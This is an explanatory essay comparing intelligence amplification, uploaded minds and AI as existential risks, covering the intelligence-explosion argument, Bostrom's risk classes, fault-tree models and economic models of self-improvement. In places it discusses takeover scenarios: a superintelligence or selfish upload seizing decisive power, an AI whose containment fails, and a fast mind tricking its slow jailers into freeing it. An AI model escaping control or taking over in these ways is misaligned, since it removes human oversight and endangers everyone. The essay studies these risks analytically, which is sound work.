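# Runaway intelligence from amplified humans, uploaded minds and artificial intelligence, compared as existential risks

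## The three pathways and the question they raise

A runaway intelligence is a mind that improves its own ability to think, or builds a more able successor, and keeps going until it is far ahead of every other mind. Since the 1990s, writers on existential risk have argued that such a mind could destroy civilisation or permanently worsen its future. They have usually considered three candidates: a human with a biologically enhanced brain, a human brain copied into a computer, and an artificial intelligence. The same argument is used for all three, but it may not apply equally well to each.

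The argument began with machines, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed every human at every such activity could therefore design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added the proviso that the first such machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted the passage and doubted that such a machine would be anybody's tool, comparing the idea to humans being the tools of rabbits.

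Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence might come from computers alone, from large networks together with their users, from interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or from biological improvement of the brain. He did not include copying a brain into software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists that possibility alongside badly programmed AI in a catalogue of ways the future could go wrong.

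### What makes a risk existential

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world government that halted all further development, and had surveillance good enough to defeat every revolt, would qualify even if it killed nobody. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom sorted the outcomes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, which range from sudden extinction to the slow loss of whatever people value.

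Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, rather than to humans, so a future in which enhanced or artificial successors take over from humanity is not automatically a catastrophe. Whether it is one depends on what the successors are like and what they do. A risk can also be real, in Bostrom's sense, even if the disaster later turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but the possibility was open given what people knew at the time, and Bostrom counts the test as the first human-made existential risk. Similarly, nobody has seen a runaway intelligence, and the case for worrying about one depends on how probable the argument for it should make us think it is.

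### Three routes past the human range

Vinge used the phrase "Intelligence Amplification" loosely for the routes that contrast with AI, including chess teams that pair a person with a program, software that helps a group think together, and the Internet itself. In the narrower sense that suits a comparison of dangers, intelligence amplification (IA) means raising the thinking ability of biological humans by genetic, medical or brain-interface means. Examples would include parents choosing among embryos for genes associated with intelligence, or a surgeon giving a healthy patient an implant to increase the flow of data into the brain. With any of these methods, the result is still a person with a body and an upbringing.

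An upload is a particular person's mind run as software that reproduces the workings of their brain, and whole brain emulation (WBE) is the technology that would produce one. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic method as scanning a brain's structure in fine detail and turning the scan into a program close enough to the original to behave as it did. A program made from a scan of a retired chemist's preserved brain would be an upload if it remembered the chemist's childhood and could carry on the chemist's work. The engineers would not have to understand how the brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that a complete record of the brain's parts, plus the local rules for how each part changes over time, would be enough.

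Imitating a person's behaviour is a much weaker achievement than emulating their brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This difference matters for safety because the hope that an upload would keep the original person's values depends on the software reproducing what goes on inside the brain. Partial brain emulation falls between the two, reproducing some of the brain's useful workings without reproducing a person. A pattern-recognition program based on the circuitry of the visual cortex would be an example.

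Artificial intelligence here means software whose abilities do not come from copying a particular brain. Engineers may write it directly, train it on data, or evolve it through variation and selection. Large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, are the familiar example. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses the term more broadly, to include emulated brains and even human brains with sufficiently powerful implants. His definition is useful for asking whether superintelligence will arrive at all, but less useful for asking how dangerous it would be, because an amplified human or an upload starts with a human being's goals, while an AI starts with whatever goals its training or programming gave it.

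In late 2026 the three pathways are at very different stages. AI systems already do a growing share of the research used to improve AI. No one has emulated the brain of any mammal. The Allen Institute and Japanese partners have run a detailed model of a mouse's cortex, which is only part of its brain, on a supercomputer, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. Zanichelli and colleagues place all whole-brain work on mice and humans at the proof-of-concept stage. It is disputed whether anyone has emulated even a fruit fly's brain. The company Eon Systems claims to have done so and plans to attempt the mouse next, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by a co-author of a long study of the field, lists the components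 that a viable emulation needs, including wiring that changes with experience, and concludes that no existing model has them all. After other virtual flies spread across social media in September, Patrick Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Human enhancement yields small gains, well within the existing range of human ability.

### Superintelligence, takeoff and singletons

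A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Chalmers suggests that it should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. A single system that could outdo the leading physicists, generals and diplomats at their own work would qualify, but a chess program would not, however well it plays.

Vinge called a human-level mind that runs very fast "weak superhumanity". He doubted that speed alone could take a mind beyond human intelligence, since a dog's mind run for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight. But a weakly superhuman mind could still be formidable. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, giving the prisoner years of subjective time to devise helpful advice that would also set the prisoner free. An upload on fast hardware would be in the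 same position even if no one had improved its mind.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human ability to superintelligence. It would be fast if a laboratory built a system equal to its best engineers in January and the system's successors far outclassed all of humanity by March, and slow if the same change took forty years. Opinions on the likely pace have varied widely. Vinge wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, after the decisive event. Chalmers argued only for "within decades", though he thought "within years" was not unreasonable.

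A singleton is a single decision-maker with no rival able to oppose it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) defines it by its power to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine or self-enhanced upload that had overtaken everyone else. The term is neutral, and Bostrom thinks a good singleton could end arms races and other problems that independent powers may be unable to solve among themselves.

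### The argument in six premises

Chalmers reconstructed Good's reasoning as a deduction: there will be human-level AI, soon afterwards AI above human level, and soon after that superintelligence. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of inclination, or deliberate prevention. The deduction ends at superintelligence, which could be extremely good, so an argument for existential catastrophe needs further steps. A version that fits any of the three pathways has six premises.

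1. People can make a mind somewhat more able than the best minds of today.
2. That mind can work on improving itself or on building a successor.
3. The returns on this work are large enough for the process to run away.
4. The mind in the lead gains decisive power over everyone else.
5. Its goals conflict with human survival or flourishing.
6. Nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

Chalmers supports premise 1 in part by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to match it. But being able to match human intelligence does not guarantee being able to exceed it. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems, and notes that ordinary reproduction is not extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same weakness,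 because past a certain point, making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. To get anything beyond the original brain, someone would have to speed up the copy, multiply it or alter it.

Premise 2 requires a particular kind of ability. A mind could surpass everyone at poetry and law and still be unable to make better minds. In Chalmers's analysis, the loop needs a capacity that can be used to increase itself, and programming skill is a plausible candidate, because a program that is better at programming can write one that is better still. An amplified human who wanted to go further would instead need genetics or neuroscience, and would have to wait for the results.

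Premise 3 depends on whether each gain in ability leads to a comparable gain in the next round. Chalmers calls the assumption that it does the proportionality thesis and considers it the most promising one to challenge, since if a 10% improvement led to a 5% improvement, and that to 2.5%, the gains would shrink toward zero. Chalmers also suspects that a biological core limits speed, and perhaps thought, so that brain enhancement would be at best the first stage of an explosion.

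Premise 4 depends on how sudden the process is. Bostrom describes an upload that reaches superhuman intelligence while everyone else remains at roughly human level, then uses its advantage to invent technologies that no one can match. A more gradual process would leave rivals close behind. The premise also depends on which abilities grow. Chalmers notes that the capacity to take over the world is distinct from intelligence, and increases with it only to the extent that the two are correlated.

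The conflict of goals in premise 5 could arise in different ways. Bostrom's example for AI is a programming error, in which a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked. The example for uploads is an egoist who prevents others from following, with no programming error involved. Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying humans was clearly safer, but he was left unsure because humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, and a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

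Premise 6 distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a disaster that humanity can recover from. Societies have learned to handle most dangers by suffering them and adjusting, but Bostrom points out that existential risks allow no second attempt. This is obvious for extinction. Where people survive under a bad singleton, the reasoning is more political. A badly run state loses ground to its neighbours, its citizens leave, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. A singleton, as Bostrom observes, has no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance and mind control a bad one might last forever.

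The argument needs every premise to be true, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give the whole argument about 26%; at 95% each, the figure would be about 74%. Even if a premise is false, other routes to disaster remain. If the returns were poor and no one ever pulled ahead, competition among many enhanced minds could still erode what people value, a possibility that Bostrom lists separately. The premises also may not be equally plausible for an amplified human, an upload and an AI. Premise 3 is harder to defend for a human whose next improvement takes a generation. For an upload of a decent person, the argument depends mostly on premise 5, and on whether that decency would survive the upgrades.

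## How early lists of existential risks classed them

The best-known early lists of existential risks do not include amplified humans, uploads and AI together, even though the same six premises fit all three. Bostrom's 2002 list has entries for AI and uploads but mentions amplified humans only as a source of safety. Vinge's 1993 essay discusses AI and amplified humans but not uploads. Later writers mostly treated uploads as a kind of AI, which simplifies the list but hides some important differences.

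### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom sorted existential risks by how they end rather than by what causes them. He took the names of the classes from a poem by T. S. Eliot and a book on relativity by the philosopher John Earman. In his definitions of the classes, a "posthuman" society is one whose members have, through technology, much longer lives and much greater mental and physical capacities than people have now.

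| Class | What happens | Entries, in Bostrom's order |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or on purpose | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology; nuclear war; shutdown of a simulation that humanity lives in; badly programmed superintelligence; an engineered pathogen; accidental misuse of nanotechnology; something unforeseen; physics experiments; natural disease; asteroid or comet impact; runaway global warming |
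| Crunch | Human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman | Resource depletion or ecological destruction; a world government or other static order that stops progress; evolution towards a less intelligent species; technological arrest; something unforeseen |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow part of what is possible and desirable | Takeover by an upload; flawed superintelligence; a repressive global regime; something unforeseen |
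| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value | Evolution that erodes humanity's potential or core values; destruction by extraterrestrials; something unforeseen |

Bostrom roughly ranked the risks within each class by probability, as a basis for discussion. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs, just below the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. Takeover by an upload came first among the shrieks, ahead of flawed superintelligence. That order looks dated, because the upload entry supposes that uploads arrive before human-level AI, and AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation.

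AI appears in two classes because the same mistake, giving a superintelligence faulty goals, can end in two ways. The result is a bang if the machine annihilates humankind, and a shriek if it takes over and carries out its goals in a world that still contains some kind of posthumanity. The boundary is less clear than it looks, because a machine that survived human extinction would itself be intelligent life that began on Earth. On a strict reading, the death of every human would therefore not be enough for a bang. Bostrom addresses a similar difficulty in a footnote, where he concludes that a badly programmed superintelligence holding humanity back forever would be a shriek, unless the machine was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself.

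The only entry specific to uploads is a takeover by one selfish upload that improves itself. No entry covers an upload that kills everyone, though the definitions allow for one. A repressive global regime could arise in nearly the same way as the upload's takeover. Bostrom imagines a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, thereby fixing the group's own values on the future. For the people living under it, this regime may differ little from rule by a superintelligent upload.

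In both cases the danger comes from a large lead in intelligence. Bostrom thought it extremely unlikely that robots about as intelligent as people would exterminate humanity in a conventional war, a scenario then common in the mass media.

The first of the whimpers does not require such a lead. In an appendix, Bostrom explains that human evolution is slow mainly because humans take at least fifteen years or so to reproduce, whereas uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the resources. They could also foresee where competition was heading and alter themselves in advance. Those who spent resources on "hobbies", activities with value but no productive use, would be at a disadvantage to those who did not. With almost perfect property rights, the hobbyists would survive with a shrinking share of the total; without such rights, they might die out. Society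 could tax everyone else to keep the hobbyists competitive, but this would fail if even some societies declined to do it, so Bostrom thought the only reliable protection might be a singleton. His argument puts uploads in the same class as AI, separate from biological humans.

### Amplified humans as a safeguard

None of the four classes includes intelligence amplification, but it comes up twice as something helpful. One of the crunches is that people with less intellectual talent might have more children, so that humanity slowly evolves into a less intelligent species. Bostrom thought this unlikely to matter, partly because genetic engineering would soon let parents give their children genes that correlate with intellectual capacity. His policy recommendations then named "intelligence augmentation", along with information technology and surveillance, among technologies that could reduce a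 wide range of risks. It would make people smarter individually and collectively, and help them enforce necessary rules. He saw a strong initial case for pursuing all three as vigorously as possible.

In a footnote, Bostrom concedes that enhancement could make evil people better at pursuing their ambitions, and adds that people can also use hammers to crush skulls. He still judges enhancement well worth promoting. The footnote covers ordinary misuse by bad people, but not an amplified person who goes on to amplify themselves further. Bostrom doesn't explain why he leaves that case out. The most likely reason is that human generations are slow, a point he relies on in the appendix.

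Bostrom classed superintelligence as both a risk and a remedy, but amplification only as a remedy. He recommended superintelligence because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and having it early would help with other risks, especially those from nanotechnology.

Vinge had been less sure about amplification nine years earlier. His essay is about one event, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, rather than a list of disasters, and it treats the different routes there as alternatives. He thought amplification was a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of building a mind, and building on a human ought to be easier than working out what humans are and then building a machine that is all of that. He also thought amplification was already under way, mostly through people who did not think of their work as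 amplification. If he was right, amplified humans would be an early danger as well as an early safeguard.

Vinge's brief warning about an elite comes from one of his informal reviewers, who pointed out that amplification for individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge doesn't say what the elite would do or whether anybody could remove it, and then turns to the legacy of deadly competition in human evolution. He also says that software that helps groups run their meetings would, in politics, simply strengthen whoever makes the rules. Both comments are about unequal power among people, which need not be permanent and so need not be existential in Bostrom's sense. An enhanced elite would resemble one of the shrieks only if it secured its position against every later challenge.

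Amplification is also part of Vinge's best case. He thought that if people could choose how the transition went, they would ask for humans to become their own successors, with kind treatment for those who preferred to stay as they were. His worst outcomes included physical extinction, but he did not consider it the most frightening possibility. He pointed to how humans treat animals, and imagined minds equal to a human's doing menial work inside larger ones. In his notes for a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), Vinge again listed AI, the Internet and amplification as possible paths, and asked how to make the bad versions less likely.

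Bostrom cited the 1993 essay in his entry on badly programmed superintelligence. He seems to have taken from it the idea of a runaway machine but not the doubts about enhanced people.

### Uploads as a kind of AI

Whether an upload counts as an AI affects which disasters people have in mind when they work on "AI risk". Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, and the computer engineer Wei Dai argued about this online in 2012. Dai had listed several dangers that the phrase seemed to leave out. One was a "Malthusian" world in which uploads copy themselves until each earns barely enough to keep running. Another was an upload singleton that settles permanently into a form much worse than the best possible superintelligence. Shulman replied that both were AI risk because brain emulations are AI by standard definitions, and he cited Chalmers's article on the singularity as an example. He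 was also willing to include the gradual evolution of posthuman values.

Chalmers's article does support him. Prinz (2012) notes that the article's first premise, that there will be AI before long, assumes that the brain is a machine which people will eventually be able to emulate. In that argument, an emulated brain is a central case of AI.

Dai thought that most people who hear "AI risk" think of a machine, designed from scratch or loosely inspired by the brain, that rapidly destroys civilisation. He quoted a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, that presents uploading as an alternative to AI. Shulman answered that writers addressing a broad audience describe emulation as a form of AI, while specialists talking among themselves sometimes contrast the two. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky's chapter was in a book for a fairly general audience, and it mentioned none of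 the disasters that Shulman wanted to include.

Dai also worried that researchers who associate "AI risk" with physics accidents might conclude that their own work is fine as long as it is unlikely to destroy the Earth immediately. He thought the real problem was how to "build or become" a superintelligence that shares human values, and that any progress is harmful if it leaves less time to solve this problem without helping to solve it. Shulman made the stronger argument about definitions, as Dai had little evidence about usage beyond a few examples. But Dai's description of the problem is more useful for comparing pathways, because "become" covers both uploads and amplified humans.

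Later taxonomies of AI risk nevertheless followed Shulman's usage. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to study accidents in nuclear plants and elsewhere. It starts with the disaster at the top and works down through the events that would have to combine to cause it. In this tree, catastrophe requires six conditions at once:

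- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- somebody builds a "seed AI", meaning a first system able to improve itself;
- attempts to contain it fail;
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum give two main kinds of seed AI, an AI of novel design and a whole brain emulation, and either would meet the second condition. They class partial brain emulation as novel design because at least part of its design does not come from the human brain. A program could therefore draw heavily on the brain and still be classed separately from an upload. They add that a partial emulation might have human patterns of thought without human motives, which could make its goals harder to make safe.

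Once a seed exists, the same later conditions apply to it whatever its type. An emulation of a kind person would start with kind goals, but the tree has no separate path for this, so a modeller would have to express it as a lower probability that the goals turn out unsafe. Barrett and Baum treat each event as either happening or not, and give no probabilities because they thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They let the effect of safety measures vary with the type of project. For instance, a review board might find it easier to oversee a large laboratory building a brain-inspired AI than an AI that emerged from existing computer networks.

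Uploading also appears among the ways to reduce the risk. Barrett and Baum list it there, along with brain-computer interfaces, as a form of human enhancement. Enhanced humans might keep up with an AI for much of a slow takeoff and so prevent it from gaining decisive power, but in a fast takeoff they would be left behind like everyone else. Barrett and Baum add that the technology might arrive too late, and that enhanced humans might build an unsafe superintelligence themselves. An upload could therefore cause a catastrophe or help prevent one, depending on how it used its abilities.

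Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, arranged several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and whose actions cause the disaster. They mention uploading as one way to reach human-level AI in a world where technical difficulties or a permanent ban have delayed anything more intelligent. Their upload is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's because it is dangerous without running away. Such uploads might speed up hazardous science or replace human workers. They might also lack consciousness, in which case a world that had uploaded everybody would look lively but be "subjectively dead". Turchin and Denkenberger think this last risk is low, but add that uploads could also differ from the originals in subtler ways, including in their values.

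Turchin and Denkenberger mention amplified humans in only one sentence. In their discussion of robots gradually replacing humans, they remark that genetically modified human-robot hybrids could do so too. They say so little partly because their classification is about AI. Elsewhere, Turchin made a broader chart of about a hundred possible causes of human extinction, sorted by mechanism and by the period in which each could happen.

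### Reasons for and against a single category

The strongest reason to group uploads with AI is that the upload in Bostrom's catalogue improves itself through the same loop that Good had described for machines. The leading mind would also have the same power, and the harm would be just as permanent, whether it began as a person or as a program. Anyone who wanted to prevent one system from pulling far ahead of the others would have good reason to watch both.

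Amplified humans fit this pattern less well. Any self-improvement loop among them would be limited by the pace of biology, which weakens the case for a sudden lead and hence for first-mover power. The harm is also less clearly permanent, because an elite made up of many mortal people could quarrel, lose its advantage as others caught up, or die out. Vinge's view that amplification is the easier route is a reason to think about it early, but only a weak reason to expect a runaway process, because a route that is easy to start can still be slow.

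Even uploads and AI differ in ways that the single label "AI" hides. Their initial goals come from different sources, so they call for different precautions. Engineers building an AI have to specify or train its goals correctly, while people making an upload have to choose whose brain to scan and check that the copy has kept the original's character. A numbered list of AI risks that Afflictor reposted includes uploads as "one route to AIs" but gives three ways in which they would be unusual AIs: their goals would be safer, they would be less likely to reach extreme intelligence, and they would be more likely to be able to suffer.

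Bostrom classed risks by outcome, which avoids the argument over whether an upload is an AI but does not show which precautions to take. Two shrieks may require completely different precautions, and a single precaution, such as testing an AI's goals before giving it any power, may help against both a bang and a shriek. A fault tree is better for choosing precautions because it links each one to the event it could prevent.

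### The posthuman ideal behind the classes

Bostrom's definitions also include a judgement about what the future ought to be like. A crunch is a future in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. In one of the crunches he lists, technological arrest, this happens because the transition proves too difficult. A peaceful and prosperous humanity that stayed human forever would therefore count as an existential catastrophe.

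*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced the four classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The new dividing line was "technological maturity", meaning a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Flawed realisation would presumably now include an upload imposing its own narrow preferences on a technologically mature world, and a future in which machines without conscious experience replaced biological minds. The new classes still involved judgement. Bostrom wrote that permanently closing off any transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe, and that the other classes were comparable in seriousness to extinction.

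Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that this ties the study of human extinction to the values of a small group. They call the outlook "techno-utopian" and trace it to the beliefs that posthuman lives could be much more valuable than present ones, that people ought to maximise total well-being, and that the long-run future has overwhelming moral importance. They point out that this view puts a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction by nuclear war, and they doubt that many people would agree. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and in a survey of philosophers fewer than a quarter were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view can still be correct, but argue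 that relying on a single one is risky when so much is uncertain.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes the complaint more sharply. It objects to Bostrom's rule of thumb, which was to maximise the chance of an "okay" outcome, on the grounds that "To just be okay is not okay." It also criticises the use of lists, because a numbered list is quick to read and resembles a government briefing, so readers can accept its assumptions without seeing an argument for them. One of these assumptions is that humanity gets only one chance. According to the chapter, this presupposes an AI or a doomsday weapon that becomes fully functional as if overnight. That criticism applies directly to runaway minds, since a gradual takeoff would leave time to notice mistakes and respond.

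Some critics think Bostrom was too fond of the posthuman, but an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies calls his idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat.

Bostrom's 2013 paper already contained material for a reply. He argues that nobody yet knows which futures are best, so it makes sense to preserve humanity's ability to find out and to act on what it learns. On this reading, stagnation is a catastrophe because it permanently removes an option, and people can regret that without wanting to become posthuman. He also argues that concern about existential risk does not depend on utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, sees the human future as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty, and an existential catastrophe would end or drastically curtail it. Bostrom adds that an existential catastrophe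 is not bad by definition, since it might prevent a worse one.

The argument for keeping options open is strong against a world government that forbids enhancement and crushes all dissent. It is weaker against people who could become posthuman but choose, generation after generation, not to. They would never have lost the option, but if they kept declining it until the Earth became uninhabitable, the 2013 scheme would class their history as permanent stagnation. The appeal to other moral theories is also limited. Cremer and Kemp accept that many theories give reasons to prevent extinction, but say this does not show that those theories support the rest of the outlook.

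They propose studying extinction and catastrophe separately from the question of which kinds of society are good. Turchin and Denkenberger come close by counting only human extinction and the end of civilisation, and expressly leaving out wider losses of potential. Under this narrower definition, Bostrom's egoistic upload drops off the list if it keeps civilisation running, even though most people would consider permanent rule by such a being a disaster. Barrett and Baum tried to avoid the issue by not defining a major catastrophe. They still had to assume, for their model, that losing control of its own destiny is not inherently catastrophic for humanity, and they admitted that people could contest this.

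The dispute matters little when judging an AI that kills everyone, because nearly every moral view condemns that outcome, but it matters much more when deciding whether to refuse all three pathways. If remaining human forever is a catastrophe, a permanent ban on enhancement, uploading and advanced AI would replace one existential risk with another. If it is not, such a ban could be a legitimate way to avoid a destructive takeoff, provided people could enforce it and were willing to accept what they would give up.

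## When improvement feeds on itself

The first three premises of the argument lead from a slightly more capable mind to a runaway process. They do not depend on whether that mind is a person, an upload or a program, so we can examine them in general form first and ask later how well each pathway fits.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry but declined to guess how later ones would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. He wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion of intelligence.

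Good's reasoning supports less than that. A machine that is better than people at designing machines should be able to improve on itself, but the improvement could be tiny, and it could take a century. Chalmers's proportionality thesis deals with the problem of tiny improvements, and the argument then works by induction. If each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and superintelligence means 100 times the human level, 49 generations would be enough. If the gains halve each time instead, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

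Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one kind of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. In principle the loop could start below the human level, with a system that was unintelligent in most respects but able to improve itself. He considers three ways the loop could fail: human intelligence may already be close to the maximum, people may be unable to build anything above their own level, or the gains may diminish. He finds the first unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the limit. He takes diminishing returns more seriously, but replies that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what gets designed. His example is that Alan Turing's abilities led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing important. The example is suggestive at best, since Turing could draw on much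 earlier work in mathematics and engineering.

The second problem with Good's reasoning is time. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. In a version that Yudkowsky published in 1996, computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are themselves computers, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, then six months, and so on, so the whole infinite series takes four years. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. The argument relies on the unstated assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but in most fields the work gets harder.

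### A model with one parameter

A simple model allows for that difficulty. Let A be the ability of the minds doing the research and E the total research effort so far. Suppose A = E^r, where the returns parameter r is the number of times ability doubles when total effort doubles. Suppose also that the improved minds do the research themselves, so that effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A.

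To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. But the researchers are now twice as able and supply effort twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. If r is greater than 1, this factor is below 1 and the doublings get shorter. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes six months.

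| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 16-fold gain | Time to a roughly 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 7.5 years | about 510 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 3.3 years | 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 2 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

At r = 2 the doublings take 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and so on. The times sum to 6/(1 − 0.707), so ability in this idealised model becomes infinite after about 20.5 months. No physical system can reach infinite ability, so in practice growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. At r = 1 every doubling takes 6 months, which is exponential growth. At r = 0.5 the doublings take 6, 12, 24 and 48 months. If a runaway process is one where each round takes no longer than the last, r =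 1 only just qualifies.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, uses the same parameter for AI software. It begins with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling requires only 3 papers, and the requirement continues to grow by half each time, the first doubling takes 2 months, the second 1.5, and the whole infinite series eight months. By the formula above, r is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster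 than the difficulty.

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson work out a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so systems that can already do all of AI research at the start improve roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year. Over that first year, the length of the first doubling matters at least as much as r, which governs the long run.

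The value of r would not stay constant either. Eth and Davidson expect it to fall eventually, reaching zero at whatever physical limit exists for a given amount of hardware. They see no good reason for this limit to be only slightly above the human level, because humans are presumably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible.

### How long each round takes

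In the model, every gain feeds back into research immediately. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, and a round may include a wait that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

Nuclear physics shows how much this matters. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi supervised in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and without them the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had produced the same multiplication factor alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster for the same return per round. Yudkowsky stresses that he is not arguing by analogy,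 and that a pile of uranium, unlike an intelligent system, will not try to push the control rod back out.

If each round of improvement takes 25 years, because each improved generation has to grow up before it can improve the next, four rounds take a century. Very high returns could make each generation's gain larger than the last, but they could not make the generations arrive sooner, so the time between rounds would not shrink as it does in the model. The same objection applies more weakly to machines. Eth and Davidson put r at about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Both figures are higher than most estimates for software, though Eth and Davidson think they may be too high. But hardware improvements typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan,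 Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on software, because a company can put an improved AI system to work on its successor almost at once.

Even software improvements have to wait for training, which can take three months or more for a leading AI system. If training always took three months and each new system were twice as able as the last, a thousandfold gain would take two and a half years. Eth and Davidson think training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. Developers who made training 30 times more efficient could use part of the gain to cut a two-month training run to a third of its length, and use the rest to train a system ten times larger. They can also improve an existing system without retraining it from the beginning. Chan and colleagues mention similar workarounds but say it is unclear how far they can go, and that there is no direct evidence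 on how much time-intensive steps would slow the process.

### Ideas get harder to find

The most common economic objection to a runaway process is that research becomes harder as the easy discoveries run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bloom and colleagues on industries from agriculture to semiconductors. In these industries, with a fixed number of researchers, a 1% larger stock of technology raises the rate of new discoveries by well under 1%, so steady growth has required more and more research.

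This is good evidence against an explosion driven by a fixed number of human researchers, but weaker evidence against one in which discoveries enlarge the research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues analyse the difference using elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Better algorithms affect the discovery of new algorithms through two loops. In the first, existing knowledge makes the next discovery easier or harder. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems do more research. The strength of the second loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates by itself when the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

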